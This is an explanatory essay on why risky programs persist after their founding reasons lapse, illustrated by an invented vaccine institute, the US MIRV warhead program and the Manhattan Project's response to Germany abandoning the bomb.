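# How Organizations Keep Risky Programs Going After the Original Reason Is Gone

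## What it means for a program to outlive its reason

Governments, companies and charities usually give a reason when they start a large program. Sometimes that reason stops applying before the program ends, as when the disease it targeted disappears or the enemy turns out never to have had the weapon that prompted the program. Some programs then close, but others continue, and the people who run them give a different reason for the same work. Sociologists have studied this since at least 1911, when Robert Michels published his book on German socialist parties, but mostly in organizations that put nobody in danger, such as unions and health charities. The question is harder for programs that can hurt outsiders, such as nuclear weapons, reactors and the work of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time.

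A change of reason is not a bad sign in itself. The sociologists Thompson and McEwen treated goal setting as a problem that every organization has to solve repeatedly, because goals depend on what the surrounding society wants or will tolerate. They complained that analysts tend to take an organization's goals from its official documents once and then lose interest in them. If they are right, an organization that never revised its purpose would be unusual, and an outsider has to judge a new reason on its quality, because very little can be inferred from its being new.

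### The terms, in an invented example

Suppose a country founds an institute to make a vaccine against a fever that kills about 400 children a year. The work requires staff to grow large amounts of live virus in a building at the edge of a city. The health minister defends the plan in parliament with four claims: the fever is spreading, the vaccine will prevent most of the deaths, no foreign manufacturer can supply enough of it, and the building will contain the virus.

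The minister's defence is the founding rationale, meaning the reason given for starting a program, stated as claims that could turn out false. Each of the four claims is a premise, a factual claim on which the rationale depends. The claims need to be ones that could turn out false because a vague label can serve for decades without any event showing it to be wrong. In *Organizations as Action Generators*, the organization theorist Starbuck (1983) analysed every transcript of problem-solving he could find and noticed how vague the labels were. Managers talk about "the cash problem", for example, which fits any amount of cash. "National health security" would be a similarly vague label for the institute, whereas evidence could disprove "the fever kills 400 children a year".

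Fifteen years later, doctors record the last case, and the premise that the fever is spreading lapses. A premise lapses when it stops being true or when someone shows that it never was. An auditor's discovery that a foreign manufacturer had spare vaccine all along would also be a lapse. A rationale can still hold after one of its premises lapses. A minister who learns of a foreign supplier while children are still dying can argue that a home supply is more dependable. But once the fever is gone, the other three premises can no longer justify the program.

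The institute stays open. Its director tells parliament that the fever might come back from abroad and that the country needs a vaccine stockpile. This is a replacement rationale, a reason for continuing that takes over after the founding rationale has lapsed. Ten years later, a new director talks mostly about training young virologists, and her successor about jobs in the district. Throughout, the staff grow the same virus in the same building. The whole sequence is called rationale drift, a change over time in the reasons given for a program whose main activity stays the same.

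A lapse is a change in the world, or in what people have found out about it, while drift is a change in what people say and write. A director might talk about training while the fever is still killing children because her audience is a university, which is drift without a lapse. Another might keep quoting the 400 deaths for years after the last case, which is a lapse without drift. An outsider who reads only the speeches will wrongly conclude that the first director's program has lost its original reason, and will fail to notice that the second's has.

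The founders could have made all this easier by writing a stopping condition, which states in advance what would end or pause a program. The institute's might have read, "If five years pass without a case, the staff destroy the virus and the institute closes, unless parliament votes to give it a new purpose."

### Four situations that look alike

For a year or so after the last case, a passer-by would see the lights on, staff at work and virus in the freezers, whatever was going on inside.

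The institute may be closing, but a program that is stopping can look for a while as if it is continuing, because contracts take time to run out and virus stocks take time to destroy safely. A columnist in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* thinks managers who have fulfilled their mission should disband and resist the temptation to do good in areas where other institutions are stronger. The column also quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought this was difficult because the closer a public-service institution comes to its objectives, the harder it works at what it is already doing.

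Or the institute may be continuing for a new and sound reason. Suppose a related fever breaks out across the border, and the institute's virus is the only available starting material for a vaccine, as epidemiologists with no tie to the institute confirm. A reason is sound, roughly, if it would justify founding the institute today despite the dangers. A sound reason can still look suspicious if it appears just when the director needs one.

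The new reason may also be weak. Training virologists is a decent aim, but they could learn on a harmless strain. Starbuck argues that weak reasons come easily because organizations mostly act first and find the problem afterwards. Workers make goods on a given day because the founders hired them to, not because someone has just discovered a need for the goods. Solving the original problem does not break this habit, since managers can cite any resulting success or opportunity as grounds for carrying on.

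Starbuck's main example is Facit, an office-machine maker that employed 14,000 people in 1970 and whose top managers saw mechanical calculators as its core business. When electronic calculators appeared, the managers classed them as a "competitive threat", a category they had used for years, which let them respond with their existing plan. As losses mounted, they closed the typewriter and office-furniture factories to save the calculator factories. The board eventually sold the company, and the new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what the factories could produce. No one at Facit had to lie for this to happen, because the managers' reason was broad enough to cover almost any event.

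The remaining possibility is that the stated reason never influenced the decision-makers. Perhaps the minister wanted a large employer in a marginal district and cited the fever because it was a respectable reason. The end of the fever then changes nothing, because no decision depended on it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe a milder version. Organizations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting programs and departments that law, the professions and public opinion treat as normal, whether or not the programs work. They then let daily work diverge from official plans and rely on good faith instead of inspection. A country could, for example, found a vaccine institute mainly because respectable countries have one.

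Starbuck cites one study in which only four of 233 decision processes closely followed the textbook order of noticing a problem, weighing the options and choosing. This shows that the official account of a decision is often too neat, but not that the stated reasons were false, since people can reach a decision in a muddled way and still mean the reasons they give for it.

The people who start a program may also have different reasons for it. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, describe a line of research that treats organizations as battlefields, where shifting factions compete and the organization does what the winning coalition prefers. If the minister wanted the jobs and the chief medical officer wanted to save children, the fever was the real reason only for the medical officer, and the effect of its disappearance depends partly on which of them is still in office.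 An outsider generally needs papers from the founding period to tell a weak new reason from an insincere old one, because the later speeches could be identical in both cases.

### Why risk matters

If the institute only wasted money, continuing it for a weak reason would be an ordinary administrative failure. The cost of the building is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. It is the same whether the institute closes tomorrow or in thirty years, so it is not a reason to choose either. People find this hard to act on. In laboratory experiments as well as in boardrooms, they show escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it.

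Every year that the staff grow the virus, there is some chance that it escapes, and a year without an accident does not lower the chance of one the next year. While the fever was killing children, the country benefited from taking that risk. After the last case, it benefits much less, perhaps not at all. The danger may even have grown, because if vaccination stops, children born later will have no immunity and an escaped virus could infect more people. A program can therefore become unacceptable even if the institute's staff change nothing about how they work.

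The people who bear the risk also have fewer ways out than donors do. Families who live next to a virus laboratory have no donations to withhold, whereas supporters of the American polio charity could stop giving when it took up a new mission after the Salk vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) recounts that donations fell for about ten years.

A risky program may still be worth running after its original reason is gone. If the institute closed and the fever came back, children would die because of the closure. But the risk raises the standard that a replacement rationale has to meet, and the program has to keep meeting that standard for as long as it runs.

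### Goal displacement and goal succession

Goal displacement occurs when means, such as budget or survival, become the goal in practice. *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji* (Miński, 2017) notes that American scholars credit Michels with discovering it. Michels had held posts in the German Social Democratic Party, and he watched a party that preached equality build a salaried hierarchy. His *Oligarchy* gives figures for the party's training school in Berlin: of 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in the party or the unions as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. People who make their living from an organization have reasons to keep it going. The leaders built a strong organization to carry out a radical program, then gave up the radical parts to protect the organization. Michels concluded that the party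 had bred the tendencies it was founded to fight. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, found a similar reversal among ordinary officials. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), he described groups in which activities that began as means become ends. He applied the idea to bureaucracies in 1940, and the sociologist Peter Blau summarises the result in his part of *Organizations* (Blau, Perrow and colleagues): managers insist on rules for the sake of consistency, officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and the office loses the ability to adapt.

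In Michels's account, leaders stand to lose their livelihoods, while in Merton's, habit alone can lead officials to displace goals, so goal displacement is not enough to prove bad faith. Michels also overstated his case when he called the process a law. In the 1950s Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, in which two rival parties competed for office and the leadership changed fairly often. Tolbert and Hiatt list several likely causes, including the small pay gap between officials and printers, but they add that nobody can say how much each one contributed.

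Goal succession occurs when an organization adopts a new goal after reaching or abandoning its old one. Sociologists usually trace the phrase to Blau, who studied government offices in the 1950s and found them less rigid than Merton's account suggested. When managers judged staff by statistics, for instance, the staff became anxious and competitive, then repaired the damage by quietly consulting one another. Blau argued that an organization that has reached its goals needs new ones to give its members something to work for and to justify its existence. The standard case is David Sills's 1957 study of the polio charity. The charity had a full-time staff and long contracts by the time the vaccine arrived, and it announced its new mission in 1958.

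Succession is public, because somebody has to announce the new goal, and it may be entirely healthy. Displacement can go on for years without any change to official documents. Either process may produce a replacement rationale, and readers can rarely tell which one did from the wording alone.

### The steps an outside judge takes

The order in which someone examines the reasons for a program matters, especially which one they examine first. Someone who begins with the latest reason will probably find it plausible, because it was written to be plausible, and will have no earlier reason to compare it with.

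1. Write down the original reason as separate premises, using documents from the time. Later recollections are poor evidence even from honest people: Starbuck cites research in which people's memories shift to justify what they have already done.
2. For each premise, find when it lapsed, who in the program knew, and how soon they knew it.
3. Find what keeps the program going. This may be money, careers or contracts, or it may be only that nobody's job includes asking whether to stop.
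4. Test the replacement rationale as if the program did not exist yet. Leave out the sunk cost and count the risk still to come.
5. Compare the program with others that people did stop after a similar lapse. If nobody has ever managed to stop one, the trouble may lie less with the present managers than with the kind of program it is.

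## Writing down the original reason: multiple-warhead missiles

The United States developed a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) to put several separately aimed nuclear warheads on one missile. The program's original reason is hard to write down because officials gave at least six, to different audiences. The best known was that a missile with one warhead might not get through Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that kept those defences small, but the United States went on deploying MIRVs. Whether the program had outlived its original reason therefore depends on which reason it started with.

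### How MIRV works

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead inside a re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects it on the way down through the atmosphere. Engineers first added more warheads in a simple arrangement called MRV, which scatters them in a fixed pattern around a single target. The Navy chose MRV for its Polaris A-3 submarine missile. A MIRV missile carries a small manoeuvring platform, the "bus", which releases each warhead on its own course, so three warheads can go to three targets or approach one target along different paths. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a once-secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, traces the bus to space vehicles that put several satellites into different orbits.

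Missiles with multiple warheads had to carry smaller ones. Brendan Green and Austin Long give the figures in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, a collection edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016). The land-based Minuteman III carried three 170-kiloton warheads, while earlier missiles had carried a single 1.2-megaton warhead. The Navy's Poseidon could carry up to 14 warheads of 40 kilotons each. The military benefit depended on the target. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields as a single ten-megaton warhead, but at most 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos.

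### Choosing and dating the documents

The best document to start from is usually the one that released the money, such as a memo, a directive or a budget decision. Its writers address people who already know the program, so they have less need to promote it. In November 1964, for example, defence officials told the Navy's missile office to design Poseidon with MIRVs and better guidance, and made destroying hardened military targets a goal. Outsiders may wait decades for such documents. Budget testimony comes out sooner, and senators can ask follow-up questions, but the witnesses are seeking funding. Founders write charters for the public, as OpenAI's did, and often state goals so broad that the organization can't clearly fail to meet them.

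Statements about reasons have two dates, the day someone made them and the period they describe. A general who explains in 1976 why the Air Force wanted something in 1962 gives evidence about both years, but better evidence about 1976. Even the recorded date of a statement can be wrong. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara revealed MIRV to the public in an interview with *Life* magazine. The physicist Richard Garwin later dated the interview to 1965, but Krepon's *Why MIRV?* dates it to September 1967. The difference matters because the Soviet Union began building its Moscow defence between those dates, in the summer of 1966, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016).

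Historians variously date the decision to the middle of 1964, that autumn's budget review, January 1965, when President Johnson authorized the program, and the spring of 1965, when the Pentagon settled the funding. These are successive steps, so it is safer to treat the whole period as the founding. Johnson announced his decision without using the term MIRV, so searching his speeches for that word won't find the announcement.

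The next step is to break the stated reason into claims. "We need MIRV to get through Soviet defences" contains two. The first is that the Soviet Union has, or will have within the missile's lifetime, a defence that can stop a large share of single warheads. The second is that separately aimed warheads will get through when cheaper measures, such as decoys, will not. Either claim could turn out to be false while the other is true, so each needs its own line.

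### Six arguments, some of them late

Krepon, an arms-control analyst, sorts the public arguments for MIRVs into five. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told a House committee in 1969 that the United States had to hedge against "Galosh", the NATO name for the Moscow defence, and against Soviet anti-aircraft missiles that might be converted to stop warheads. McNamara had told *Life* that more warheads would exhaust Soviet defences and also match weapons better to targets. Foster also argued that MIRVs would strengthen the American position in arms talks, and that nobody could be sure the Soviets had not already tested MIRVs, which made a ban hard to trust. Senator Henry Jackson warned in 1972 that the Soviets had more launchers and bigger missiles, and that if they pursued MIRVs aggressively, they could gain a lead that the United States, with its smaller force, could not reduce.

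The sixth argument never came up in hearings. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger knew that giving up MIRV would enrage the Pentagon and its supporters in Congress.

Several of these cannot have been original reasons for MIRV. Bargaining strength, the difficulty of checking a ban and trouble with Congress are reasons not to give MIRV up, and official talks on limiting such missiles began only in November 1969. Jackson's argument also came too late, because in the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many strategic missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union. The feared "missile gap" had turned out to be in the United States' favor.

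Domestic politics did matter at the start, though in a different form. McNamara had capped the number of missiles, and MIRV let him add warheads more cheaply while refusing the Air Force more Minutemen. Some Air Force officers resisted MIRV for that reason, and others because they preferred large warheads. Green and Long conclude that domestic pressures hindered accurate, silo-destroying weapons at least as often as they helped them.

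This leaves targets and defences as the main candidates for the founding rationale, with cost as a supporting argument for either.

### Targets or defences

In 1968 Senator Mansfield asked Foster whether MIRV had been the American response to the discovery of a missile defence around Moscow. "Not entirely," Foster answered. He said that planners in 1961–62 had found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, and that splitting the payload was a way to cover them. They found afterwards that the same idea worked against defences. Leitenberg's case study *The Origin of MIRV* reprints this answer and a similar one from March 1969 by Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary. Laird rejected a senator's suggestion that MIRV was a response to missile defence, because Congress had been funding MIRV research before anyone knew about the Moscow system. Both men were declining a popular argument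 for a program they supported, which makes them more believable than most witnesses.

Two analysts outside the Pentagon agreed with Foster. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told senators in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to dispersed targets, and that the answer to missile defences was unguided clusters of warheads. Ron Tammen's 1973 book similarly described MIRV as an economical way to cover more targets.

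But Laird's point about dates is weaker than it seems, because officials were worried about Soviet defences long before they found one at Moscow. A Pentagon committee recommended multiple warheads as a countermeasure in early 1958, and CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* cites presidential science advisers who doubted in 1961 that American missiles would reliably get through after 1963. An expected defence can motivate a program as well as an existing one. Kieninger makes the opposite mistake when he writes that the Moscow sites triggered MIRV, since by his own dates Johnson authorized it about eighteen months before construction began. The premise that fits the record is that the Soviets were going to have a defence, and Laird's answer does not address it.

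Wohlstetter's distinction is also too neat. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who studied the Navy's missile program, thought that the wider spacing of MIRVs made them considerably better at getting past defences. Garwin adds that a good enough radar might be able to tell decoys from warheads, while extra real warheads would certainly work. Defences alone were therefore a reason to choose MIRV over other ways of putting more objects in the sky.

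Ruchonnet handles this by considering each reason alone. He asks whether the United States would have adopted MIRV only to penetrate defences, or only to increase the number of warheads, and answers that it probably would have in either case. The method is good, but his answers deserve some discount because he wrote at a weapons laboratory four years after the treaty and concluded that MIRV was still fully justified. He also concedes that the policymakers' views and prejudices mostly went unrecorded.

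Garwin thought McNamara wanted insurance against a future defence, while the military wanted to destroy more targets. Leitenberg considers this somewhat oversimplified for the earliest years, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred a single large warhead and civilian officials had to persuade them otherwise. McNamara's position is also disputed. Leitenberg describes him as a strong supporter of MIRV, while Kieninger says he opposed the program around the time of the *Life* interview.

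Because the testimony conflicts, it helps to look at what the engineers had to build. The November 1964 instructions for Poseidon called for accuracy, which is essential for destroying a silo but does not help a warhead get past an interceptor, so they are strong evidence for the targeting reason. The finished missile is evidence that getting through defences also mattered. The Navy's engineers wanted to avoid a heavy silo-destroying warhead, and the argument that many small warheads would get through defences better helped them win permission to abandon it. Both reasons shaped the hardware, but no one can show that bargaining strength or verification did.

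### What the 1972 treaty did

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets were already building the Moscow site and had no interest in another. The public case for MIRV had assumed that the Soviet Union might soon shoot down a large share of American warheads, which it could now do only by breaking the treaty.

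In 1969 Foster came close to stating a condition for stopping MIRV. He said that if the Soviets turned out not to be protecting their cities, MIRV could become a subject for negotiation, but he promised only talks. Talks followed, and in 1974 they produced a tentative limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs on each side.

Kissinger told senators in a briefing on 15 June 1972 that MIRV had begun as a hedge against missile defences and that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. The American lead in warheads depended on MIRV, and he said in the same briefing that this lead would last through the period of the agreement.

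A private memo shows how useful the missile-defence argument had become. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told Kissinger that it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress" if the Soviets kept a defence of their capital. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* lists the memo as Top Secret. Packard may well have believed that Soviet defences were a danger, but he was plainly also thinking about how Congress would view MIRV without them, which is a reason to give his department's public testimony about them less weight.

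### Checking Schlesinger's testimony

On 4 March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, why the United States needed MIRV if the Soviets deployed no missile defence. Schlesinger said it did not, and that "we would not deploy it in the absence of ABM", meaning anti-ballistic missiles. He said the purpose of MIRV research was to be ready in case the Soviets broke the treaty.

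The deployment dates do not fit this. Minuteman III became operational in June 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. According to the Department of Defense's own history, when Schlesinger took office in 1973, the Navy was completing its Poseidon deployment and the Air Force was installing Minuteman IIIs. The Air Force eventually converted 550 of its 1,000 Minutemen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) cites an estimate of about 2,200 warheads on American land-based missiles in 1975. If each of the 1,054 missiles had carried one warhead, the total would have been less than half that.

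The Moscow defence still legally existed, so on a charitable reading the "absence" that Symington asked about had not quite arrived. But a defence of one city is a weak reason to convert more than half of the Minuteman force, and this reading doesn't explain why Schlesinger spoke of research when the missiles were already in their silos.

That same day, he also told the committee that submarine missiles suited his new strategy of selective strikes and were no longer mainly for use against cities. His *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975* (1974), released that day, argued for a range of options between doing nothing and a massive counterattack. These other reasons would have been just as strong if the Soviets had dismantled every interceptor. His answer to Symington is therefore poor evidence of why the United States had MIRVs and better evidence of which reason he expected a sceptical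 senator to accept, though he may simply have answered carelessly.

### Lapse, or one reason among several

Officials cited targets as a reason for MIRV in 1964, 1967 and 1968, before the treaty of May 1972, and the record does not show that anyone had to argue for deployment again after it. Both facts count against the view that missile defences were the founding reason and that another reason replaced them after the treaty. Garwin recalled that when the Soviet defence threat disappeared, "We did not really consider giving them up." Leitenberg goes too far in saying that the Nixon administration never gave the slightest thought to not deploying MIRV, because Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, told his superiors at the State Department that a MIRV ban combined with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. But the supporters of a ban had lost before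 the treaty was signed.

The evidence fits better with a program that had two founding reasons and lost most of one. Krepon takes a similar view in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), ranking the Soviet buildup and the targeting of Soviet forces above everything else. He points out that the treaty did not slow Soviet missile production, then 200 to 300 a year. But the buildup was added later as a reason, so the reasons did change over time. Kissinger's 1979 description of MIRVs as a counterweight to growing Soviet numbers would have made little sense in 1964, when the United States was far ahead.

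If a program has two reasons and each is enough by itself, it will survive the loss of either one, even if everyone acts in good faith. Critics who had argued only about Soviet defences won their point in 1972, but the program continued. It is useful to ask officials whether they would stop if a particular reason no longer held, ideally before any of the reasons fails. Symington asked this nearly four years after deployment began.

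A reason may survive without being a good one. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully. In 2010 the United States decided to limit every Minuteman III to a single warhead so that each side would have less incentive to strike first.

The table sets out the reasons as premises that evidence could refute. Where someone was describing an earlier period, it gives both dates.

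| Premise | Source | Audience | Date | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet targets outnumber the missiles available to hit them | Foster, in Leitenberg | Senate appropriations committee | 1968, about 1961–62 | A target list that existing missiles could cover with one warhead each |
| Adding warheads costs less than adding missiles | McNamara, in Krepon | *Life* readers | September 1967 | Full accounts showing that MIRV cost more per warhead than new missiles and silos |
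| The Soviets will have a defence that can stop many single warheads | Foster, in Krepon | House Armed Services Committee | 1969 | A treaty that keeps the defence small, with evidence that the Soviets are obeying it |
| Decoys will not reliably fool such a defence | Garwin, in Leitenberg | Readers of a paper on the arms race | 1983, about the 1960s | Tests in which decoys fool a radar as good as the Soviet one |
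| The Soviets will put MIRVs on their larger force and take a lasting lead | Jackson, in Krepon | Senate | 1972 | A ban on MIRVs that the Soviets keep |
| MIRVs will strengthen the American position in arms talks | Foster, in Krepon | Congress | 1970 | Talks in which the Soviets concede nothing in return for limits on MIRVs |
| The United States cannot tell whether the Soviets are obeying a ban | Foster, in Krepon | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 1969 | A finding that radar and satellites can detect the flight tests a MIRV needs |
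| A ban would set the Pentagon and Congress against the president | Hyland, a Kissinger aide, in Arms Control Wonk | Readers of his memoir | 1987, about 1969–72 | Private papers showing that military chiefs and leading senators would have accepted one |

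## Finding when the reason failed and who knew: the atomic bomb and the missile gap

The 1972 treaty gave critics of MIRV a public date to argue from, but most premises fail out of sight. An enemy abandons a weapon in secret, spies find out two years later, the staff hear a rumour, and the public reads about it in someone's memoirs. The question "When did the reason fail?" then has several true answers, and people tend to pick the one that helps their case. It is safer to record five dates:

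1. when the premise became false
2. when the program's leaders knew
3. when the staff knew
4. when the public knew
5. when the program changed because of it, if it ever did

Suppose the last child falls ill in 2000 in the example of the invented vaccine institute. The director sees convincing figures in 2002 showing that the disease is gone, the laboratory staff hear in 2003, and the newspapers report it in 2006. In 2010 the staff are still growing the virus. By then the institute has run for ten years without its original reason, but nobody knew that for the first two. The director therefore has eight years to answer for, including four in which she knew and the public did not.

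An outsider is trying to measure the gaps between the dates. If the leaders take a long time to find out, either the fact was hard to discover or nobody looked. If everyone else finds out much later than the leaders, the cause is usually secrecy. The gap between the leaders finding out and the program changing deserves the most attention. If they know and the program carries on unchanged, they either have another reason for it or are ignoring the news.

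### The German decision of 1942

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that such bombs might be possible, and the Army took over a full production program in the summer of 1942.

By then Germany had already decided against a large program. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) describe two steps in this decision in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the German leadership ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the army handed its uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent roughly 10 million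 marks on nuclear research during the war (about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate), compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project.

Popp and his co-authors go further and argue that a German bomb program never started. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, though two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done so in a few days in 1940. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists tried harder than that, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort to build a bomb. The dispute matters little for dating when the original reason failed, since on either view Germany had no large program while the Americans were building theirs.

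The wording of the premise matters more, because it can move the first date by two and a half years. "Germany is building a bomb" was false in 1942, but the founders' claim was closer to "Germany may be building a bomb, and it would be too dangerous to guess wrong." The project's leaders assumed that German scientists had the full support of their government and industry, and the Nuclear Museum quotes the justification that "any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous." A premise about a risk lapses only when someone has good enough evidence to dismiss the risk, which in this case took until the end of 1944. An outsider should write down both versions.

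The leaders might have found out sooner by studying German scientific journals. German scientists, including most of those a bomb program would have needed, published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Peierls went through the German journals for the British in the early years of the war and found no sign of a crash program. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, sent a security officer a newly published German paper whose writers seemed not to know something essential. He warned that they might be pretending. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof. But they think the Americans probably never studied the German literature systematically, so at least part of the delay came from not looking.

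### What Alsos found at Strasbourg

In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, launched the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for German atomic research. Boris Pash, an Army intelligence officer, led the team, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific chief.

According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found the German physicists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed his way into a hospital laboratory and caught six of them dressed as medical staff. They told him almost nothing. The useful evidence was in their ordinary letters and papers, which Goudsmit began reading when he arrived on 3 December. They showed that as late as August 1944 the Germans had only just begun work on a reactor and had not separated a useful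 amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. Goudsmit judged that their work was about as advanced as the Americans' had been in 1940.

Accounts of the mission usually date the discovery to November, as Goudsmit did in a recollection quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The city fell in November, but according to Houghton's chronology, the scientists did not read the papers until December. The difference is only a week or two, but it matters because Rotblat, the one scientist known to have resigned over the news, also left in December.

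The leaders became certain at different times. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, was in France and believed Goudsmit immediately. He told Eisenhower's chief of staff that the general could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed to. Groves's office still wanted a second opinion. On 18 December it sent Moe Berg, an armed American agent, to hear the physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to kill him if he seemed close to a bomb. Berg decided he was not. When Groves reported the Strasbourg findings to Army intelligence in March 1945, he wrote only that they tended to confirm "that the Germans are now behind us". December 1944 is a fair date for when the leaders knew, though Groves's written report was more cautious.

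Alsos is also a small, clear example of a program outliving its reason. It was set up to find out how far the Germans had got. In September 1944 Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence from day to day, promised to close the atomic side of the mission once it was clear that the Germans had made no progress. Goudsmit wrote to his wife on 10 December that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission received its own equipment and more staff in January, and Houghton shows that it turned to keeping German uranium, laboratories and scientists away from the Soviet Union. On 15 March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers attacked a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army was going to reach it first. The new purpose may well have been sound, but Furman's promise to end the work had been based on the original one.

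### Japan as a target before Germany was ruled out

The news from Strasbourg would have mattered little to the Manhattan Project's leaders if they had always wanted the bomb for something else. On 23 April 1945, Groves wrote to the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, examined whether Groves's claim was true.

The earliest support he found was in the minutes of a meeting on 5 May 1943, where Bush, Groves and three other members of the committee supervising the project discussed where to use the first bomb. The general view was that the target should be a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific island base. One general suggested Tokyo, but others said the bomb should sink in deep water if it failed to explode. They chose Japan over Germany because they thought the Japanese were less likely to learn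 anything from a dud.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The committee preferred Japan partly because its members feared German science, so the discussion assumed that Germany was a threat. Three months later the same committee warned that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long. Makhijani calls his evidence "fragmentary" and the meeting a blue-sky exercise. He was less careful in *Nuclear Targeting* (2003), where he wrote that the members had "ruled out Germany" as the first target and decided on the Japanese fleet, although the minutes record only a preference.

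Other evidence is mixed. In late 1943 the project chose the B-29 as its bomber. Hewlett and Anderson, the government's official historians, took this as proof that Japan was the target, because the Air Force never meant to use the B-29 in Europe. But when Groves mentioned a British bomber as a possible backup, the head of the Army Air Forces insisted on an American plane, so national pride may also have played a part. Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop* reports that Groves later claimed Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to use the bomb on Germany on 30 December 1944, when German troops had just broken through in the Ardennes. This claim is hard to reconcile with Groves's "always", but it also rests on his memory, and the notes he and the secretary of war made at the time do not mention it.

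A third candidate for the real purpose comes from Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the point of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. "Whatever his exact words, his real meaning was clear," Rotblat wrote. This is one man's memory after 41 years, but it fits Groves's orders at the time, which from 1942 onward included keeping the work secret from the Soviet Union. Groves managed the project but did not found it, so his private view in 1944 is poor evidence of why Roosevelt approved the work.

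A better source for the founders' reasons is the memo Bush sent to Roosevelt in March 1942. Bush wrote that successful use of the bomb "might be determining in the war effort" and that it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy got there first. Makhijani contrasts this memo with the later assumption that Japan was the target, but it supports the opposite reading at least as well, because only the second point depended on Germany. The United States had been at war with Japan for three months when Bush wrote, and a weapon that could decide the war was worth having against either enemy.

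Like MIRV, the project therefore had two founding reasons, one of which lapsed. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". This was before the news from Strasbourg, so nobody invented the Japanese reason to keep the project going after that news. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Pacific war continued, and ending it was a reason in its own right, whatever one thinks of how the United States then used the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon to strike first. That seems right for the leaders as a group. For many of the scientists, Germany had been the main reason, so its surrender left them with much less reason to continue.

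### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Rotblat had doubted his reasons for being at Los Alamos from the start. He told an interviewer that he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut (reprinted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). By late 1944 he could see that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, and then he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

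Security officers kept Rotblat's example from spreading. They accused him in a thick file of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

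Rotblat talked with colleagues before he resigned and long afterwards, and pieced together why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct, and some of them thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work. Because Rotblat left, his account may be hard on those who stayed. But it includes one reason that would count as sound, ending the war, along with some that have nothing to do with the bomb's purpose.

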